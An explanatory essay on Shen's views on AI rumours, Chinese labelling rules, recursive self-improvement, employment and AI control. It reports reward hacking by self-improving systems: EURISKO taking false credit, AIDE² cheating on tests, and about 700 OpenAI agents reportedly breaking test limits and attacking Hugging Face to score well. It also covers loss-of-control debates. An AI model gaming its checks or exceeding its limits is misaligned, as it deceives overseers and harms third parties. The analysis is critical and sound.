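*New sources of inaccuracy* (2025), a commentary on hallucination research, stresses that a model has no intention to deceive. This matters for policy because fines that may deter a forger won't deter a model. To readers, though, a forgery and a model's error can look the same. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* lists AI-made stories that China's internet authority had singled out as false. One gave the death rate of Chinese people born in the 1980s as 5.2 per cent, and another reported that a fruit seller had been fined 1.4 million yuan. Both are as precise and as easy to believe as the invented bank result.

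Zhang Shiyao and Shen want platforms to act before a rumour spreads. Platforms would score each item on signs of AI generation, the behaviour of the accounts behind it and the speed of its spread. They would put a warning label on low-scoring items, limit the distribution of medium-scoring items until a person had reviewed them, and bring in outside authorities for high-scoring ones. A pop-up would make readers pause before opening highly emotional material. The report does not give the score thresholds for each step or describe a trial of the system.

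### Shen and the Chinese rules

China already had two main sets of rules in this area. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that isn't offered to the public. Article 4 bans content that threatens the state or the socialist system, along with "false and harmful information", and requires steps against discrimination. Providers must also protect personal data, label AI-made content and handle complaints, according to a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. PwC noted that the government had dropped the fines proposed in its April 2023 draft. According to PwC, the government preferred to have companies correct problems first, and would suspend the services of those that refused or committed serious violations.

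The labelling rules are more specific. The government released them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September together with a mandatory technical standard, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). They require labels that users can notice, such as a line of text or a spoken notice, and hidden labels in the file's data. They cover writing, pictures, sound, video and virtual scenes, according to the full text in *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法*. Platforms must check for labels and preserve them, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had already told creators in 2023 to label AI-made content prominently, according to a news story on Tsinghua University's website.

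The 2026 rumour report is the clearest guide to Shen's position on these rules. In it, Zhang Shiyao and Shen accept the labelling duties and ask for more in three places. First, they want hidden labels to survive uploading. Platforms often re-encode users' files, which strips out the hidden data, and Zhang and Shen object that no binding system makes platforms recognise one another's labels. Second, they want regulators to look beyond single posts and accounts to the models and mass-production tools behind them. Third, they want the early intervention described above. They do not ask for any rule to be relaxed, and they do not discuss the 2023 measures by name. Shen's team had taken a similar position on the metaverse.

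The request about hidden labels is the easiest to defend, since a label that disappears on upload is of little use. Early intervention is much riskier, because platforms would have to act before anyone knew whether a story was true. Suppose one post in 1,000 is an AI rumour, and a system catches 95 per cent of rumours but wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. Out of a million posts, it would catch 950 rumours and flag 19,980 other posts, so about 95 per cent of the flagged posts would be flagged wrongly. Human reviewers could correct many of these mistakes, but the compilers also want defences that respond within milliseconds, which leaves no time for review.

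The report proposes that the system raise its alert level when a little-known subject, strong emotion and a direct threat to people's interests occur together. Many true warnings also combine these features, so the system would be especially likely to flag them by mistake. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading false statements after he had warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. A system built on these signals could have held back his message too. The report proposes no way for users to appeal.

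Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, supported labels at the Global Times forum but pointed out that they do not show whether content is any good. In her view, problems arise when people give AI tasks it is unsuited to and then fail to check the results, so people should make the final decision in finance and medicine. Her approach suits the problem of hallucination better than the labelling rules do, because the person who asked DeepSeek about banks already knew that an AI had written the answer and would have learned nothing from a label.

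## Jobs, self-improving AI and living with machines

Shen says he spent most of his energy in 2026 on using AI to make algorithms improve themselves. He explained why in a long interview with the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), published on 14 June 2026 under a headline about AI as a self-evolving "new species". Much of the text refers to Shen in the third person and credits him with proposing various concepts, so the ideas are his, but some of the wording may be the outlet's.

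### From code to a single system

His argument starts with models that write code. Earlier AI systems depended on people to gather the training data, design the model and tune it. A coding model can do some of this work itself. It can generate better data, design a better model, make itself run faster and write the program that trains its successor. If the successor is better at these tasks, it can repeat the process, which is called recursive self-improvement. Shen expects that beyond some critical point the lifespan and energy of human engineers will no longer limit progress, though he does not say how to recognise that point.

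Shen argues that many productive jobs are essentially procedures that a machine can execute, so a model that writes code and operates other software can do work far beyond programming.

Shen also thinks skilled users get much more out of AI than others do. He compares an ordinary prompt to a pebble thrown into a forest, which lands on the most trodden path, so the model gives a safe, conventional answer. An expert's prompt is more like a set of coordinates that links distant fields and forces the model to work within tight constraints. He concludes that people and machines will work as one system, and calls this a structural necessity of AI.

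Shen's point about skilled users is plausible, and his own prize-winning story depended on his repeated demands for a better ending. His explanation that expert prompts make a model draw on deeper computing resources is weaker, because a standard language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each piece of a word it writes. A good prompt may produce a longer chain of reasoning, but so may a plain request to think for longer.

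The bigger problem is that the conclusion does not follow from the premise. If AI can improve itself without its engineers, it may later stop needing expert users too. Shen answers that people will still be needed to set the standards everyone uses to judge the results.

The later parts of the interview cover creativity, what large models cannot "swallow", and the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In this outline, AGI comes at the end of a process that begins with coding models, so its arrival depends largely on whether that process speeds itself up.

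### How far self-improvement has got

In *递归自我改进*, a survey of the field up to 21 November, Wang Lingyi (2026) counts an improvement made with AI as self-improvement only if it lasts into later tasks. A model that gets a better answer by thinking for longer has not improved itself, because the next user gets the same model as before.

Several systems now pass this first test. AIDE² ran for eight days without human help and found seven improvements to its own software. ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent by changing the tools and instructions around the model but not the model itself. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) edited its own parameters directly and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models gained nothing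 or got worse.

These results support Shen's claim that AI can help to improve AI, but not yet the acceleration he expects. Zhao Zhimin (2026), in *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的*, found no public evidence by late September that an improved system was also better at designing the next improvement. That ability affects whether gains level off or accelerate. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to a system's score and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.5, the total gain can never exceed 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20 points. If r is above 1, every round adds more than the last. Seven successive improvements could occur in either case.

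The cost of checking also slows progress. Wang cites research in which checking accounted for 74.8 to 93.6 per cent of the cost of self-improvement. At those shares, even if generating ideas cost nothing, the total would fall by only 6 to 25 per cent. Progress would speed up much more if checking also became cheaper.

Shen described a more detailed version of his own method to Xinzhiyuan in October 2026. An inner loop improves a particular algorithm, and an outer loop improves how the team finds problems, designs experiments and chooses between solutions. He reported seven interim results, in fields from data compression to nuclear fusion simulation, and nearly fifty other projects, some of which had failed. The outer loop would make the process recursive. To show that it works, the team would need to find that later projects achieved more than earlier ones for the same effort, which successes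 in seven different fields cannot establish.

He also argued that a team with one ten-thousandth of its rivals' computing power can still beat them on particular tasks if it searches more cleverly. That can be true for well-chosen problems, but in the best-known mathematical race of 2026, a company with thousands of AI agents overtook two mathematicians who had been working on the problem for almost a year.

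### The ZeeLin connection

Shen has a commercial interest in self-improving AI as chief scientist of ZeeLin (智灵动力). The June interview moves straight from his claim that coding models are the starting point of self-improvement to the release of ZeeLin 0.0.6, and links to the company's website. The product breaks a goal into steps that users can follow and keeps "skills" that it revises after use. This is a recognisable form of self-improvement, but the description includes no test results. The ZeeLin team had also begun using the product to train a one-billion-parameter coding model for research.

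Xinzhiyuan presented two recent investments as being in line with Shen's work. The AI researcher Tian Yuandong's team had raised $650 million for self-improving AI, and OpenAI had put $4 billion into placing engineers with its customers. These investments show what investors expected to pay off, but they are not evidence that ZeeLin's product works.

The team already had a business interest in the technology it studied. In September 2024 it described having an industrial arm of more than 600 people working on AI, the metaverse and robots, according to Tsinghua University. In the October interview Shen invited companies with stubborn technical problems to contact the team through Weibo. His confidence about the technology calls for the same care as the team's earlier sales forecasts for virtual-reality headsets.

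### Results that people can check but not explain

Shen proposes that science should accept innovation that is "unexplainable but verifiable". People usually trust a result because they understand the reasons for it. He argues that an AI may search through possibilities too complicated for any human explanation, and that people can still give "limited trust" to results that pass a reliable check. Scientists would spend more time choosing questions, setting the standard of proof and working out how results can be used.

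Within three months he had a strong example from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI solved a version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This took about 10,000 AI agents some 88 hours, according to *AI 正把文化变成黑暗森林* in the WeChat column 不懂经 (2026). If all of them ran throughout, that is about 100 years of continuous work for a single agent. OpenAI then had the proof formally verified.

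In formal verification, a computer program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A person can then rely on the proof without understanding it. People must still check that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve, but this takes much less work than following the whole argument. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, the two mathematicians whom OpenAI overtook, had solved related problems with the help of AI models and were still turning the models' proofs into a paper people could read. Much as Shen expected, checking a proof had become faster than understanding it.

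By October he was more concerned about the consequences. His team had used AI to collect 118,511 mathematical conjectures from public sources and rank the top 100. Goldbach's conjecture, the best known in China, came 49th. OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and Shen thought it could as easily produce 70,000. He warned that unsorted results would pile up as "knowledge garbage" and that human checking would become the scarce resource. Proof checkers can help verify that theorems are correct, but people would still need some other way to decide which of the 70,000 are worth reading.

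Outside mathematics, the check is often the weak point. A system that improves itself against a score may learn to raise the score without doing the task. Zhao's early example is EURISKO, a 1981 program that learned to take false credit for discoveries. Hidden tests reduced cheating in AIDE² but did not stop it. 不懂经's *AI会杀死我们吗* (2026) reports a more alarming case from July 2026, in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke the limits of a test and together attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to score well. The attack would have increased trust in the agents among people who looked only at the score.

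Zhao would keep the tests and the system's permissions where the system cannot change them. Shen proposes checking in four stages: by AI, by people, by society, and finally by time. His scheme would catch more kinds of failure, but the last two stages can work only after release, so if a product does harm slowly, its users become part of the test.

Some harms have no agreed test. If a company uses an unexplainable model to choose staff and the people it hires work well, the result has passed a check. But the model may have rejected good applicants because of their age or sex, and the company never sees how they would have done. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs the reasons for the decision, which Shen is prepared to do without. His principle is therefore convincing for proofs and for algorithms that engineers can measure, but much less so for decisions about people.

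### Which work remains

Shen himself has few dated statements on employment, and the substantial ones come from 2026. The earlier views on record are mostly his team's. Its 2022 metaverse slides listed occupations at risk, such as drivers and cashiers. In *普通人如何抓住DeepSeek红利*, one of the DeepSeek guides, 陶, a doctoral student on the team, told ordinary readers that having knowledge was no longer the main advantage, because AI had made it almost free. 陶 advised them to learn to ask good questions and judge the answers.

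In June 2026 Shen made a similar point about programmers. Short videos on Douyin had popularised "vibe coding", in which people with no training describe the software they want and let AI write it. He thought the scarce skill was shifting from writing code to engineering judgement and the ability to build a business. He also saw a danger in the fact that the public could make software before society had developed the discipline to maintain it.

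His October examples show what such work might look like. The app Xiaosenlin (小森邻) has 60,000 users and a staff of two, a founder who could not program and a professional programmer. With AI's help, they cut the time to draw a diagram of 60 characters and their relationships from 138–182 milliseconds to 18–19 milliseconds. The other example, the research tool AI Scientist, has nearly 300,000 users. He Jing, an associate professor at Beihang University, supplied the ideas, built the prototype and did the engineering. In Shen's view, such cases explain why one-person companies have become possible. People in them concentrate on setting goals, judging value and controlling risk.

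Two successful products are too few to tell how many people could earn a living this way, and the founders were not typical. One got 3,000 likes with her first post about the idea, and the other is an academic at a leading technical university. The figures are also less reassuring for employees than for founders, because if two people can serve 60,000 users, the industry may need far fewer staff unless demand grows as fast as output per worker.

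In the same interview, Shen was much more pessimistic about society as a whole. He said modern society had rested on two conditions: capital could not make money without ordinary people's physical and mental labour, and escaping reality was very expensive. He argued that AI, clean energy and robots were together ending both conditions. The first change would take away the bargaining power workers have because employers need them. Shen called the dangerous future "three-layer folding" and the hopeful one "three-layer collaboration". In a repost, AI科技评论 summed up his answer on jobs as "changing position" rather than elimination, which is milder than his warning about capital.

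In June, Shen mainly described how work would be divided between people and machines. In October, he also asked whether the owners of machines would need most people at all. There is too little evidence to say whether this change in emphasis meant he had changed his mind. He gave no timetable in either discussion.

He said AI would force a reform of traditional mathematics teaching, favour experienced scholars with good judgement and young people willing to explore, and weaken those who relied on seniority. It is less clear how the young would acquire judgement. 不懂经 warns that researchers who fear AI-equipped competitors will keep unfinished ideas private. Beginners would then see polished answers and miss the mistakes and arguments that taught earlier generations what to work on.

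### Proposals from his school and the government

At the end of November 2026, Tsinghua's School of Journalism and Alibaba published a report on employment and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools and other software. Economic Daily and Beijing News quoted other members of the school and did not mention Shen, so the report should not be attributed to him. Like Shen, the school and Alibaba expect agents to put pressure on standardised, repetitive work, but they are more specific about which jobs will grow. They foresee millions of technical jobs, tens of millions of jobs in existing industries that AI makes more productive, and personal-service jobs that depend on human contact.

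The press accounts give no matching estimate of jobs lost, so the net effect on jobs is unknown. Alibaba, which also sells the agents, said that 20 per cent of the paying users of its Qianwen office agent were online merchants, who used it to analyse sales, watch the market and manage orders. That supports Shen's view that AI suits small firms, but it does not show whether those merchants hired anyone.

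Shen's list of goals, judgement and risk control describes the work of a manager or founder. The most useful addition to it is work that depends on human contact. Su Jing, an associate professor at the school, argued that understanding and concern for others become scarcer as AI takes over routine tasks. Care workers might have better prospects on Su's account, though being hard to replace does not guarantee good pay.

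In autumn 2026, the State Council's General Office issued guidance that dealt more directly with people who lose their jobs. According to China Youth Daily, the government wants to assess AI's risk to employment, and encourages companies to warn affected workers in advance, help them move to other jobs and try out a "buffer period" before unemployment. It wants AI introduced first in dangerous work and jobs that employers struggle to fill, and more cautiously in labour-intensive industries. The guidance also covers training, as well as algorithms that discriminate in hiring.

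These measures address a gap in Shen's account of people "changing position". A new job may be in another city, need different skills, or appear two years after the old one has gone. A buffer period gives workers some time, but companies under pressure to cut costs have little reason to offer one if the government only encourages it. The guidance also leaves Shen's October question unresolved, because retraining helps much less when employers need few workers of any kind than when they need workers with different skills.

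### Coexistence and control

Shen's idea of people and machines as one system is more optimistic than the view of Huang Tiejun, chair of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Huang called AI self-improvement "feasible but not controllable" in 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), an interview published on the same day as Shen's. He did not want to exaggerate the danger, and thought people and AI might coexist rationally because AI needs electricity and people need food. That is a weak reason for confidence, since power stations and farms can compete for the same land and water.

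Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, gives loss of control much more attention than Shen does. In January 2026 Xue listed the main risks as malicious misuse, technical flaws such as hallucination, and effects on jobs and income (Zhou, 2026, *Experts call for better governance to deal with AI risks*). By July, in an interview translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, Xue had replaced technical flaws with loss of control and called it the most concerning risk. Shen takes misuse seriously too, as his work on AI-made rumours shows, and he wants people to keep setting goals and controlling risk. The two differ most clearly over self-improvement without human engineers. Shen presented it in June as a way past the limits of human time and energy, while Xue said it was a stage that "must be avoided", because nobody could know how capable the system would become.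 The interviewer also asked whether people should accept a physical law that AI had discovered and experiments had confirmed but nobody understood. Xue did not answer yes or no, but spoke about the relationship between people and AI and said that people must keep ultimate control. People could use Shen's checks to find out whether such a law was correct, but not to stop the system that found it.
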